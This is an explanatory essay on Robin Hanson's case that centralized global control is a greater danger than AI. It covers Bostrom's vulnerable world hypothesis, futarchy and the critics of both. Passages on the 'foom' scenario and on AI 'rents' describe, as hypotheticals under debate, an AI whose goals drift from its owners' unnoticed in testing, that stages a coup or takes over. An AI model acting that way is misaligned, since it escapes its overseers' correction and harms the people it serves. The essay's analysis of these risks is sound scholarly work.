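# Robin Hanson's argument that centralized global control is a greater danger than AI

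## What does Hanson claim, and how does it fit his view of AI?

Robin Hanson, an American economist, has warned since about 2010 that a world government could leave civilization stagnant or end it. The warning applies to artificial intelligence (AI) because many people who fear advanced AI want governments to slow or stop its development worldwide, which would require an authority strong enough to enforce the policy. Hanson worries about that authority and would rather leave AI to competition among many firms and nations, even if artificial minds displace humans.

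Hanson is an associate professor at George Mason University. He writes the blog Overcoming Bias, where most of this argument appeared. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) is about a future economy of emulated human brains running on computers. According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, he also coined the phrase "the Great Filter" for whatever stops lifeless matter from giving rise to a civilization that spreads through space.

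Hanson posted often about AI in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, was then gathering signatures for a six-month moratorium on AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had long debated Hanson, wanted an indefinite global shutdown.

### The argument in outline

Hanson spread the argument over several posts. Put in order, it has five steps.

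1. Competition keeps civilization adaptive. In *Dangers of Competent Governance* Hanson uses the word in its biological sense: an adaptive society tends to survive and to reproduce itself. He thinks most societies were adaptive until a few centuries ago, partly because governments were too weak to manage much, so that rival groups and customs had to prove themselves against one another.
2. A single global authority removes that competition. When one power among many destroys itself, others take over its place and resources, as he points out in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*. A power with no rivals has no replacement.
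3. Fear of AI is a reason people give for building such an authority. Central power tempts people because it solves real coordination problems, and a vivid glimpse of the AI future may lead the world to vote for stopping change.
4. The authority's failures could be permanent. A world government faces no outside threats, Hanson wrote in the early post *World Government*, so it could preserve itself even while doing harm.
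5. The remedy may therefore be worse than the danger.

These steps involve three separate claims: that a world government would be dangerous, that controlling AI would take something like one, and that the result would be worse than AI left uncontrolled. A reader can accept the first and reject the other two. Hanson supports them unevenly. He has written whole posts on the dangers of world government, but *AI Risk, Again*, a March 2023 post restating his position on AI, covers the link between the two subjects in half a sentence. There he doubts that slowing past technologies to prepare for them would have benefited the world, given "the degree of centralized controls that might have been required".

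Hanson shares the view of his famously libertarian department that even the United States has too much government, but he does not oppose government on principle. He says that view is a judgement about how bad coordination problems are and how well governments handle them, so better tools for handling them would change it. He invented one such tool, futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies.

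### World government, global governance, singleton

A world government would be a single authority able to impose its decisions on every nation, and nothing like it exists. Global governance is much broader and already exists. It includes all rule-making at world scale, including treaties and international bodies. In *Will World Government Rot?* Hanson counts the United Nations and the World Trade Organization as part of global governance, along with an informal part that he thinks is growing stronger. Policy on pandemics, medicine, finance, schools, nuclear power, aviation and the media has converged across countries. He thinks this happens because officials and experts now belong to one international community and hesitate to stray far from its consensus.

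He grants that governance on this scale widens trade and migration, helps with problems such as global warming, and can suppress war. But he argues that very different peoples are hard to govern together, that unchallenged rulers are free to entrench themselves, and that a global system is "a single point of failure".

The third term, singleton, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means a world order with one decision-maker at the top. The decision-maker could be a government or an AI that had overpowered everyone else. Hanson and the people he argues with therefore fear partly the same thing, a power that nobody can check or replace, but they disagree about which route to it is likely.

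A treaty on one technology is a form of global governance, but it falls well short of a world government or a singleton. The states that sign it keep their own armies, courts and taxes, and can usually withdraw. An AI treaty would start to resemble world government only if it came with an enforcer able to overrule an unwilling great power, and more so if the enforcer's powers then spread to other matters. Hanson's point about informal convergence makes this distinction slightly less clear, since countries can end up with the same policy without being compelled. But a country can also break with a consensus, and the others can then see how it fares. Step 2 of the argument holds only if countries can no longer do this.

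### Why he expects AI to stay under competition

Hanson expects AI to have large effects. In *AI Risk, Again*, he wrote that if past trends hold, the world economy will go through a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries. It may then double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. He considers AI the most likely cause of this transition.

Hanson expects many organizations to share in this growth, and he analyses the control of AIs as economists analyse the control of managers. Anyone who runs an organization on behalf of others can divert some of its income, and economists call the diverted part a rent. Chief executives, generals and politicians all collect rents, and some generals and politicians go as far as staging a coup. Competition between organizations keeps the losses bearable. AIs might be harder to supervise than human managers, because they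 would be faster, more able and culturally more distant from their owners. Hanson thinks that even if rents doubled or quadrupled, humans would still have "a rich and growing future". A venture would occasionally suffer the equivalent of a coup, but the rest of the world would survive as long as each venture was a small part of it.

A sudden takeover by one system would break that condition. In this scenario, usually called "foom", a single project finds a way for its AI to improve itself, and the AI soon outgrows the rest of the world combined. Hanson accepts that this is logically possible, but objects that too many things must go wrong together. The project has to keep its key innovation from all its rivals while its AI is growing so fast. The AI has to be better than everyone at nearly everything, coordinate its own enormous internal workings, and act as an agent with its own plans, where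 earlier systems were tools. Its aims must end up far from its owners' aims, and the owners must fail to detect this in their tests. Hanson sees little reason in history to expect all this. The arrival of humans, of farming and of industry may each have grown from one innovation, but large parts of the world then grew rapidly together.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, Hanson first discussed milder fears, including job losses and a gradual shift of wealth to AIs. He ended with foom and put its probability at "much less than one percent". Readers on LessWrong, an online forum with many members who fear AI, singled out that figure for criticism. Richard Hanania, who interviewed Hanson the same year, reports a similar estimate in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. Hanson also told The New Yorker that an AI could not "push a button and destroy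 the universe", a remark repeated in George Mason University's *Can We Stop Runaway AI* (2023).

One LessWrong reader argued that Hanson's foom scenario is more probable than he suggests. In that scenario, the AI's goals change radically as it grows, but an AI could have the wrong goals from the start, which would remove one of his unlikely steps and raise the total probability. The same reader thought several other steps were likely and noted that people were already turning language models into agents. A second objection concerned Hanson's claim that firms and customers "roughly" choose the values of their AIs. One reader considered this the crux of the dispute and thought current methods could not achieve it. Another replied that GPT-4 clearly behaved better after training than the raw model had. The second objection is more damaging because it does not depend on foom. If developers cannot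 even roughly choose an AI's values, many competing AIs could share the same fault, and a world of small ventures would offer less protection than Hanson supposes.

In March 2023, Hanson took comfort that the chatbots of the day were especially unlike the self-improving, broadly capable agents of the foom scenario. That comfort has largely gone, because by late 2026 AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and write most of the code at the companies that build them. His other expectation has held up better so far, since several companies have models of similar strength and none has left the rest of the world behind.

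### AIs as descendants

Hanson's forecasts reflect an attitude to the future that many of his critics do not share. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that the future would not suit us even without AI. Human culture changes easily, and over the last 100,000 years it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so. In his view, our descendants will then hold values foreign to ours, and they may arrive soon enough to live alongside us and have more power than we do. People call an AI "unaligned" when its goals differ from its makers' goals, and Hanson says ordinary descendants will be unaligned by that standard too.

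He regards advanced AIs as descendants of this kind, made by us and shaped by our writings. George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists an August 2023 interview headlined "AIs will be our kids, not our killers". Hanson concedes that a single AI would be less likely than a changing world to respect the property of obsolete humans. A reader replied under the post that he had overlooked the obvious difference, which is that all humans die in the AI story. Hanson's answer, in effect, is that fast-changing human descendants might kill their elders too, and that people who feel sure they would not can rarely explain why.

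Seeing AIs as heirs matters to the argument about central power because it lets someone regard a world that passes to them as a success of sorts rather than a loss. People who don't see AIs this way will find little consolation in the survival of competition.

It also explains why he thinks moments like 2023 are dangerous. He believes most people would have voted against most past changes had they seen them coming, and that progress happened partly because they didn't. Fifty years ago the public thought it could see a nuclear future clearly, and in effect voted against it. Now that chatbots have given everyone a view of the AI future, the world may vote to stop that too, "and then also the next big one".

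It is unclear how soon Hanson expects all this. In mid-2026, a reader commented on his post against pausing AI, asking why he no longer thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. Hanson replied that he had said nothing about timescales in the post. His timeline matters because his advice has long assumed that there is time to spare. In AI Impacts' September 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, and he said much the same in 2023.

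### The posts in order

Hanson's case developed as follows after the early post of about 2010. Rough dates are based on what a post cites or on its reader comments.

- Autumn 2018: *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, the core of the case against central power.
- 16 November 2018: *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, who had argued that some future technology might destroy civilization unless policing and global governance became far stronger.
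- 20 October 2021: *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*, against a proposed pause of centuries or more for moral thought.
- Between late 2021 and December 2023: *Will World Government Rot?*
- 3 March 2023: *AI Risk, Again*.
- April 2023: *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, and on 14 April the Quillette essay.
- 25 May 2023: *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, in which Hanson asks readers to picture a world that somehow prevents forever any AI that might take control.
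- Mid-2020s: *Dangers of Competent Governance* and *Beware Competent World Govt*.
- Mid-2026: the post against pausing AI.
- 25 September 2026: *Don't Other AIs*, one of the few posts on AI in an autumn that Hanson gave mostly to morality and cultural change.

### How strongly he ranks the two dangers

Hanson doesn't say outright in any of these posts that world government is a greater danger than AI. That ranking is an inference, and the best evidence for it is a 2018 post in which he calls suicide by central power his "tentative best guess for the largest future filter" that humanity faces. He doesn't mention AI in that post, though it would be an obvious candidate. The term "filter" also covers only what stops a civilization from lasting and spreading. An AI that killed every human and then settled the galaxy would not be a filter, because something from Earth would still have lasted and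 spread. So Hanson could consistently believe that world government is the largest filter and that AI is more likely to kill the people now alive.

Hanson's probabilities also do not establish which danger is greater. He puts the chance of foom well below one percent and considers a world government "pretty likely eventually", but he does not estimate the chance that such a government would ruin civilization.

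Hanson considers the danger less urgent than his titles suggest. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he lists his old worries, that a world government might rot, commit civilizational suicide or forbid the settlement of space, but calls them "far from immediate concerns" under existing forms of government. He argues that such forms become less competent and less accountable as they grow, that people would resist them, and that a world government built on them probably would not last long. He had said something similar around 2010, when he expected a first attempt soon and thought it would end with many people vowing never to try again. This conflicts with step 4 of the argument, because a government too incompetent to survive cannot lock anything in. In the later post, he is alarmed by the prospect of a competent world government with bad goals, which he thinks futarchy, his own invention, might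 make possible.

In the Quillette essay, Hanson also says that letting central powers control change worldwide, and allow only what people widely approve, "may be a proposal worth considering", though he denies that AI is the fundamental problem. In his reply to Bostrom, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he warned that it may be very hard to weigh extreme but unlikely scenarios that favour more governance against equally extreme ones that favour less.

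Hanson comes closest to comparing the two dangers directly in a reply to a reader, who asked why he feared extinction under a world futarchy with the wrong goals but stayed so calm about a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. Hanson answered that he separates the risks any descendants would pose from the risks specific to AI, and that he sees many of the first kind and few of the second. By that distinction, a world government with the wrong goals is a general risk of the future, and so is most of what other people fear from AI.

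## How could a world government go wrong?

Hanson describes four ways a world government could ruin civilization. It could decay with age, make one fatal decision, stop people from settling other stars, or pursue a bad goal effectively. Evidence for one of these can count against another, since a government too decayed to function could hardly hold the whole world to a bad goal.

### Rot

Hanson's clearest example of rot is software. Programmers change a large program, usually piecemeal, to add features or adapt to changes in hardware and customers. Parts of the program that once worked separately come to depend on one another, so each new change disturbs more things and takes more work. Eventually the programmers change very little. Tidying the structure, which they call refactoring, delays this, but Hanson notes in *Will World Government Rot?* that they almost always end up discarding large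 systems and writing new ones from scratch.

He sees the same pattern elsewhere. Empires rise and then fall, and old firms grow more slowly than young ones. Legal codes grow more tangled and harder to change until somebody powerful simplifies them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Industries with very few firms innovate less, and strict regulation, he says, raised the costs of nuclear power so much that it greatly limited the technology's potential.

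In many of these cases, something new replaces what has decayed. Organisms die, but life on Earth keeps accumulating innovations and spreading into new habitats. An industry with many firms can keep improving even though each firm slows down. Hanson worries that a world government would be like a single organism, with nothing outside it to replace it.

The evidence for these comparisons is uneven. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. A company's chance of disappearing in a given year was about the same whatever its age, and the typical half-life was about ten years. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the disappearances, and bankruptcy and liquidation for only 8%. Hanson cites this result and bases his claim about old firms on their slower growth, not on a higher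 chance of disappearing. The two papers he cites on concentrated industries both concern an "inverted U", in which innovation peaks at a moderate level of competition. That supports his warning about monopoly, but it doesn't suggest that more competition is always better.

In December 2023 Hanson added a study that bears more directly on governments. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues, 2023) applied survival analysis, which is also used to study the risk of death in ageing people, to premodern states. The sample covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off. The pattern was similar in Europe, the early Americas and China, where dynasties rarely lasted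 more than 300 years. Droughts, coups and conquests ended these states, but the researchers think internal changes had already weakened them. Possible causes include environmental damage, growing inequality and growing complexity, the last of which is close to Hanson's own mechanism.

The levelling off is a difficulty for Hanson's argument. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so almost nobody lives past 100, whereas some states lasted for millennia. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), by Luke Kemp, one of the study's co-authors, also describes an earlier analysis of 42 ancient empires that found no ageing at all. An empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. Kemp's own dataset of more than 440 states raises a further difficulty, because the "end" of a state there can mean anything from complete collapse to a new ruling family, and China survived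 the end of every one of its dynasties.

All these states also had neighbours, and a world government would have none. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* hints at what happens as rivals disappear, using a computer model of farming states in the Old World. In the model, 30% of states collapse from within once population growth has used up the positions open to elites, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires have few rivals able to invade them, but they don't last correspondingly longer, and all of them collapse from within. This fits Hanson's argument, but internal collapse is built into every state in the model from the outset, and the mechanism is specific to agrarian societies.

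Even if a world government rotted, it might do no permanent harm. It could break up into independent states that would start competing again, much as programmers start over when a program becomes unmanageable. Hanson himself wrote in October 2026 that our civilizations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find gentler ways to adapt. The harm would be permanent only if the collapse killed everyone, or if the decayed government were still strong enough to prevent a successor.

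Hanson ends his post by asking what separates systems that renew themselves from systems that rot, which forms of global governance would rot least, and whether it would be enough to keep global rules simple and modular, with few links between them. One reader proposed a design of that sort, in which a central body handles planet-wide threats and guarantees human rights but leaves nearly everything else to smaller units that can fail separately. Ilya Somin, a law professor who opposes world government, doubts that such limits would last. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he points out that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, often during crises.

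### Civilizational suicide

Hanson's second argument is that a world government could fail without slowly decaying first. He imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when the mood turns suicidal. To live 83 years, this person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. People manage this partly because their minds are divided, so a suicidal part rarely prevails over the rest.

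Hanson's *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* applies the idea of suicide to governments. He counts both deliberate self-destruction and any spell of bad judgement, or refusal to listen, that leads to the same result. A nuclear-armed country survives only as long as nobody able to launch its weapons falls into such a state. For civilization to last, a world government would have to stay sane through every change of mood. If its mood changed every second, it would need about 10^20 safe moods in a row to last a trillion years.

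If a world government faces the same risk of ruin, p, every year, its chance of surviving T years is (1 − p)^T. A reader of Overcoming Bias set p to 13.42 per 100,000, a suicide rate for individual people, which gives a 98.67% chance of lasting 100 years and a 26.1% chance of lasting 10,000. These figures only illustrate the logic, since nobody knows how likely a world government is to destroy itself in a given year.

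The formula makes eventual ruin certain only because it holds p constant. If the risk started at the same level but halved every century as institutions improved, the chance of surviving forever would be about 97%. Other readers argued that governments are steadier than Hanson's moody individual. By one reader's estimate, a new mood in the United States has to last four years to produce a majority in Congress, and public opinion tends to drift, while Hanson's argument depends on random jumps. One reader also asked why a world government would keep a button that could destroy the world in a second, since countries built such buttons to deter one another.

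A constant risk would threaten separate countries too, so Hanson's case depends on comparing them with a world government. One such comparison is between ten independent societies, each with a 10% chance of destroying itself over some period, and a single world government with the same 10% chance. These numbers are again only illustrative.

| Arrangement | What one failure destroys | Chance that everyone is lost |
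|---|---|---|
| One world government | Everyone | 10% |
| Ten societies | Only the society that fails | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten societies | Everyone | 65% |

Ten societies are much safer than a single world government if each can destroy only itself, because all ten would have to fail for everyone to be lost. But they are much more dangerous if any one of them can destroy everyone, since all ten would then have to succeed. This second situation is one of the concerns in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Only about one failure in ten would have to spread to everybody for the ten societies to be as dangerous as the single government.

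The figure of one in 10 billion is also correct only if the societies fail independently, and Hanson's own account of elites copying one another's policies suggests that they might not. The comparison assumes that the world government has the same 10% risk as each society, although its risk might be much lower or much higher.

Some historical evidence supports containment. One reader mentioned a religious mania that led to famine among the Xhosa of southern Africa in the nineteenth century. The mania did not spread to other peoples, and some Xhosa refused to follow it. But another reader noticed that most of the mass suicides on a list Hanson had linked to followed lost battles, when people chose death over capture. Those deaths resulted from rivalry between groups, which Hanson proposes as the remedy.

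The best reply to Hanson is that war between states is more likely to cause mass death than a world government is. One reader compared national arsenals to a gun in the home of someone at risk of suicide. The reader argued that the sensible step is to remove the gun, and that disarming every state might take a world government. *Singleton*, a LessWrong post about the benefits and dangers of a world government, also predicts that the danger of nuclear war would fade under one. Another reader defended Hanson, answering that a world government would still have to arm its own enforcers, and that killing every person would take detailed monitoring and control that only such a government might have. A commenter on *Singleton* added that wars between states could return as civil wars.

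Hanson accepts that if a power is large enough to destroy civilization along with itself, its risk of self-destruction is a risk to everyone. One of his readers inferred that he doesn't believe several governments can do this today. If so, he and his critics disagree mainly about what weapons can do, now and in the future, and much less about how stable governments are.

### A ban on settling other stars

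Spreading to other stars would protect against both rot and suicide, because a disaster in one place would leave settlements around other stars intact, but Hanson suspects a world government would forbid it.

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argues that the rulers of a world government who valued their regulations would be tempted to ban space settlement beyond some manageable distance. He expects a strong world government within a few centuries, because people will want one to manage economic competition, population growth and changes in values. A distant colony could undo all of that by letting its population explode, adopting values that people at home find repellent, and eventually outcompeting the industries it left behind. Its independence would also lower the rulers' standing. Supervision would be very hard, because messages take years to travel between stars and colonists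 could not take part in government as equals without slowing every decision. A single colony that escaped control and kept expanding could cancel every success elsewhere.

The post is openly speculative. Hanson suggests that if some unidentified flying objects are alien craft, their makers must have kept such a ban among themselves for millions of years. His readers on Overcoming Bias offered historical examples. Rome at the height of its power stopped expanding because conquest produced popular generals who threatened the emperor. Ming China sent some of the largest fleets of its time as far as East Africa, then gave up the voyages and moved whole communities away from the coast. In both cases rulers chose confinement for the reasons Hanson gives, but other powers were still free to sail, which would not be true under a world government.

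A permanent ban on leaving would be extremely hard to enforce. One reader pointed out that thousands of people escape from North Korea every year and asked what kind of tyranny could bring that number to zero forever. Hanson's rulers are so strict because a single escape would defeat the ban, but for the same reason they would probably fail eventually. A decaying government would fail sooner. Even a temporary ban could do damage, though, because while everyone lives within reach of one authority, a single fatal decision can affect them all.

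*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, argues for allowing space settlement while keeping control. It proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, powerful enough to overrule the colony it helps to found. The nightwatchman would stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others, building anything that could destroy the universe, or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It would also stop any further craft from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

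The case for this extends the 65% row of the table to billions of galaxies. Even if any one star system is very unlikely to turn dangerous, some system almost certainly will, and punishment from another galaxy would arrive millions of years late. Forethought's most serious example is vacuum decay, a possible physical process that would destroy all matter in a bubble growing at the speed of light. Nobody knows whether anyone could set it off. If no such weapon is possible, much of the argument fails, though wasteful races for territory and the danger of vast suffering would remain.

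In Hanson's scenario, rulers ban settlement because they cannot supervise distant colonies. A nightwatchman would travel with the colonists, so rulers who had one could permit settlement. But it would also make central control far more durable, which in Hanson's view makes a mistake worse. Forethought accepts that the scheme would lock in a set of rules, reduce privacy, and expose every colony to the same fault if the nightwatchmen were identical. Varying their designs would reduce the risk of a shared fault but raise the chance that one of them is defective and lets a colony go rogue. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code.

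### A competent government with bad goals

Hanson's more recent fear concerns futarchy, a form of government he invented. Voters choose a measure of success, such as a formula that combines income, health and leisure. Traders then bet on how high the measure will be if a proposed policy is adopted and if it is rejected, and bets on the option not taken are cancelled. The government adopts the policy if the prices show that traders expect it to raise the measure. Traders who forecast well make money, so the prices should combine what many people know.

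Large organizations are hard to run well, which limits their size. Hanson thinks futarchy would loosen this limit, so firms, governments and alliances would all grow, perhaps up to a world government. At first he welcomed the idea, imagining a world futarchy with a widely shared, long-term goal that a collapsing civilization could not meet, which would give it a reason to prevent collapse. About a year later, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admitted that he had missed the most worrying case. A world futarchy might aim to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents pleased. He wrote that it could be very good at preventing rivals, while cultural drift would "shrink us comfortably toward extinction".

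Cultural drift is Hanson's name for how customs change when nothing weeds out the harmful ones. For most of history, a society with ruinous customs lost people and territory to its neighbours, and its customs died out. Where that pressure is weak, customs continue to change, but no longer in ways that help the society last. Hanson summarized the idea in the title of a September 2026 post, "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift". In October he named mass death and fragmentation as the ways civilizations have adapted, and he is looking for others.

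Good government can make drift worse. *Dangers of Competent Governance* warns that if competition survived because past governments were weak, a more capable government could run a society smoothly with much less competition. Customs could then drift further before the society suffered for it. But Hanson also says that he can't think of a more promising cure for drift than futarchy, provided that people give it the right goal. He expects some places to choose well and flourish and others to choose badly and decline faster, and he thinks this variety would be healthy in the long run, after a painful transition. A world futarchy would lack that variety because the whole world would share one choice of goal.

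One weakness of his example is that a government trying to last as long as possible would have good reason to worry about running out of people, and competent traders should mark down any policy that led to that. The scenario is more plausible if the measure covers only the next few decades, or if it puts pleasing present residents above survival. The danger then comes from a badly chosen measure, which voters could correct if the system let them. It is unclear how likely any of this is, because no country governs itself by futarchy. One reader thought the trend was away from global government, with the United Nations, the World Trade Organization and the European Union all growing weaker.

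Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, had earlier argued that a totalitarian world government would be dangerously durable. In a post on Econlib (2005), he asked why totalitarian regimes had been so short-lived. War ended Nazi Germany, but the Soviet Union and China softened after Stalin and Mao died, so he concluded that succession is the key to a regime's survival. He argued that a totalitarian state has to learn from freer countries or fall dangerously behind them, but that learning from them exposes its future leaders to ideas that weaken their faith in the system. A world government would have no freer countries to learn from or fear. Somin draws on a book chapter Caplan wrote on the subject to warn that new technology could help such a regime by extending its rulers' lives, screening their successors for loyalty and improving surveillance.

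Caplan and Hanson both want states to have rivals, but for different reasons. Hanson wants rivals that can replace a state once it has rotted and stopped functioning. Caplan worries about a tyranny that keeps functioning, which rivals can undermine just because the people living under it can see them. The two fears partly offset each other, because a global tyranny that rotted would at least come to an end.

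Somin thinks that global totalitarianism would be much less likely than not in the first century or two of a world government, but he illustrates how a small yearly risk of dictatorship builds up. If a democratic world government had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, he says, the risk over a century would be 37%. The correct figure is 63%, because 37% is the chance that the government stays democratic for the whole century. The higher risk strengthens his point, though the 1% is only hypothetical.

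Defenders of stronger global institutions dispute the emphasis on tyranny. An advocate writing in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, from the think tank IEET, argues that people notice the harm governments do but overlook the harm of having none. The advocate would rate life in Somalia as worse for the average person than life under Stalin. That is a fair warning about anarchy, but Caplan and Hanson are defending a world of many governments. A reader of Caplan's post objected more pointedly that would-be despots usually justify their powers by citing a foreign enemy, which a world government would not have.

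The LessWrong post on singletons also suggests, from its author's informal reading of history, that dictatorships are not very stable and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. Caplan could answer that the Soviet Union and China reformed while there were freer countries to compare themselves with. Studying societies cut off from the outside, such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, could settle the matter, but the author found no good example of a large, recent, isolated democracy.

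## Would controlling AI require that much central power?

Hanson's warnings about world government apply to an AI treaty only if the treaty would need, or grow into, a similar authority. That depends largely on how hard it is to build a dangerous AI. If it takes thousands of specialized chips, inspectors can watch the buildings that house them, but they would have to watch everyone if a laptop were enough.

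### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom makes the general case that some technologies would require very strong central power. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom credits this to luck rather than care.

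His main example is the nuclear bomb, which takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Any science student could then have destroyed a city. Even if only one person in a million wanted to, that would be thousands of people.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition is the present one, and it has three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly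 illegal. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely enough that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom sees two general remedies. Far more effective policing would deal with bombs that are easy to make, and strong global governance would deal with a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first. He lists AI among the technologies that might tempt states in this way. Some dangers would need both remedies, because one state that refused to police its citizens could endanger everyone else. At the extreme, he imagines people wearing tags with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor and officers would check. Such a system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

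He does not recommend building it. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, it gives a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. He also mentions bureaucratic sclerosis, which is close to Hanson's rot. The power he has in mind is narrow. It would have to settle the few conflicts that could devastate civilization, but it could leave states alone on everything else.

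Bostrom doubts that the world could wait for a new danger to become obvious and then quickly agree on what to do. He cites the Cold War, when the superpowers feared nuclear annihilation but managed only limited disarmament after decades of effort.

### Hanson's reply to Bostrom

Hanson responded to a draft of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in November 2018. He praised Bostrom but objected that the draft said little about the drawbacks of stronger governance. Bostrom had given them little space because he thought people already knew them well. Hanson answered that anyone who searches the far future for new advantages of governance should also search it for new dangers, such as those he had described in two recent posts.

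Hanson also doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable. He had seen no data showing that guns, germs, hacking or similar means were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though many people in technology believed this. He later added a remark by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon about equally lethal per dollar. A reader objected that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build.

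The missing trend is good evidence against a steady rise in danger, but much weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns a single future discovery that might come without a prior trend. Hanson also had a broader worry about basing policy on extreme scenarios. Lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law, and he thought policymakers had already handled extreme scenarios about nanotechnology badly. He would prioritize improving the tools of governance, so that people could have more of the benefits of governance at less risk.

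### The Tallinn debate

In May 2023 Hanson debated Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, on a livestream of the magazine Reason. More than 27,000 people had by then endorsed the institute's open letter for a six-month pause, which covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reason's *Is It Time To Hit 'Pause' on Artificial Intelligence Research?*

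Reason's *Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson* reports that Hanson opposed the pause and repeated his argument that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. Tallinn gave his own reasons in other interviews after the letter. Chace's *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast* reports that Tallinn called the competition between the leading laboratories a suicide race. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* he said that people in the laboratories already talked sensibly about coordination and care but never said when it would happen.

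A six-month pause by a handful of companies is very far from world government, so Hanson's case against central power hardly applies to the letter proposing that pause. But Tallinn describes AI development as a race, which implies a need for more central control. If each laboratory keeps going because the others do, someone has to enforce a pause on all of them, including the foreign ones.

### "This Time Is Always Different"

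Hanson returned to the subject in mid-2026 with *This Time Is Always Different*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He argues that most of the big changes of the last few centuries were unprecedented in some respect. The people who feared each change had usually welcomed earlier ones, and they could describe how the new one could end in huge losses. They often blocked it in some large region for a time, and on average those regions did badly. Hanson wants concrete reasons to expect a change to turn out unusually badly, compared with these past changes, before he will resist it.

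Hanson then considers the reasons given for treating AI as an exception. He denies that AIs are an alien species, that they will merge into a single agent, and that their effects cannot be forecast. He does not dispute some other differences, such as the greater intelligence of AIs or the speed of the change, but he thinks earlier changes were just as new in their own ways. He believes the world is going badly because of too much cultural change, a concern in his work on cultural drift, but he sees little prospect of slowing change in general and little point in blocking a few changes at random.

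Hanson also argues against a global pause. He says nobody has yet seen a committee wait until a change seemed good and then allow it. Committees have "typically just blocked change indefinitely", until outside forces overcame them. He finds the powers needed to pause AI everywhere "scary huge". He also thinks people would learn little about AI during a pause, because they learn about it mostly from experience with it.

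When a reader asked which changes he had in mind, Hanson gave nuclear energy as "the classic example". The reader replied with an unchecked list from an AI search tool of 94 operating reactors in the United States, 63 in China, 57 in France, 34 in Russia and 26 in South Korea. Hanson answered that nuclear energy's potential had been vastly larger. The reader said the same was true of trains, antibiotics and computers, and asked whether countries had blocked nuclear power or only used less of it than they could have.

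The reader makes the stronger argument in this exchange. Fear and regulation slowed nuclear power, but no committee stopped it everywhere. Each country decided for itself, and some built dozens of reactors while others built none.

Another reader noticed that all of Hanson's evidence comes from regional bans, where other regions went ahead and showed what the banning regions had missed. Under a global pause no country would go ahead, so nobody could make that comparison. This weakens the inference from past bans to a global one, but it also supports Hanson's deeper fear, because his main objection to a world authority is the loss of outside comparison. If one regulator had controlled nuclear power worldwide, France might have no reactors, and nobody would know how well they would have worked there.

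A third reader suspected that the record of past changes is biased. Opponents who are right about a danger tend to win, so the worst changes never happen, and the ones that do look better than the average proposal. That reader still thought the people warning about AI were probably wrong.

### Liability and insurance

Instead of a pause, Hanson would use legal liability to "modestly deter" the worse outcomes and set up insurance against job loss. Courts and insurers can handle both within a single country, so neither measure needs new central power.

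Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to take care. But no company can pay more than it owns, and after a catastrophe of the kind Tallinn fears there might be nobody left to sue. Liability therefore suits fraud, accidents and other limited harms much better than extinction. Hanson's word "modestly" suggests he doesn't expect more of it.

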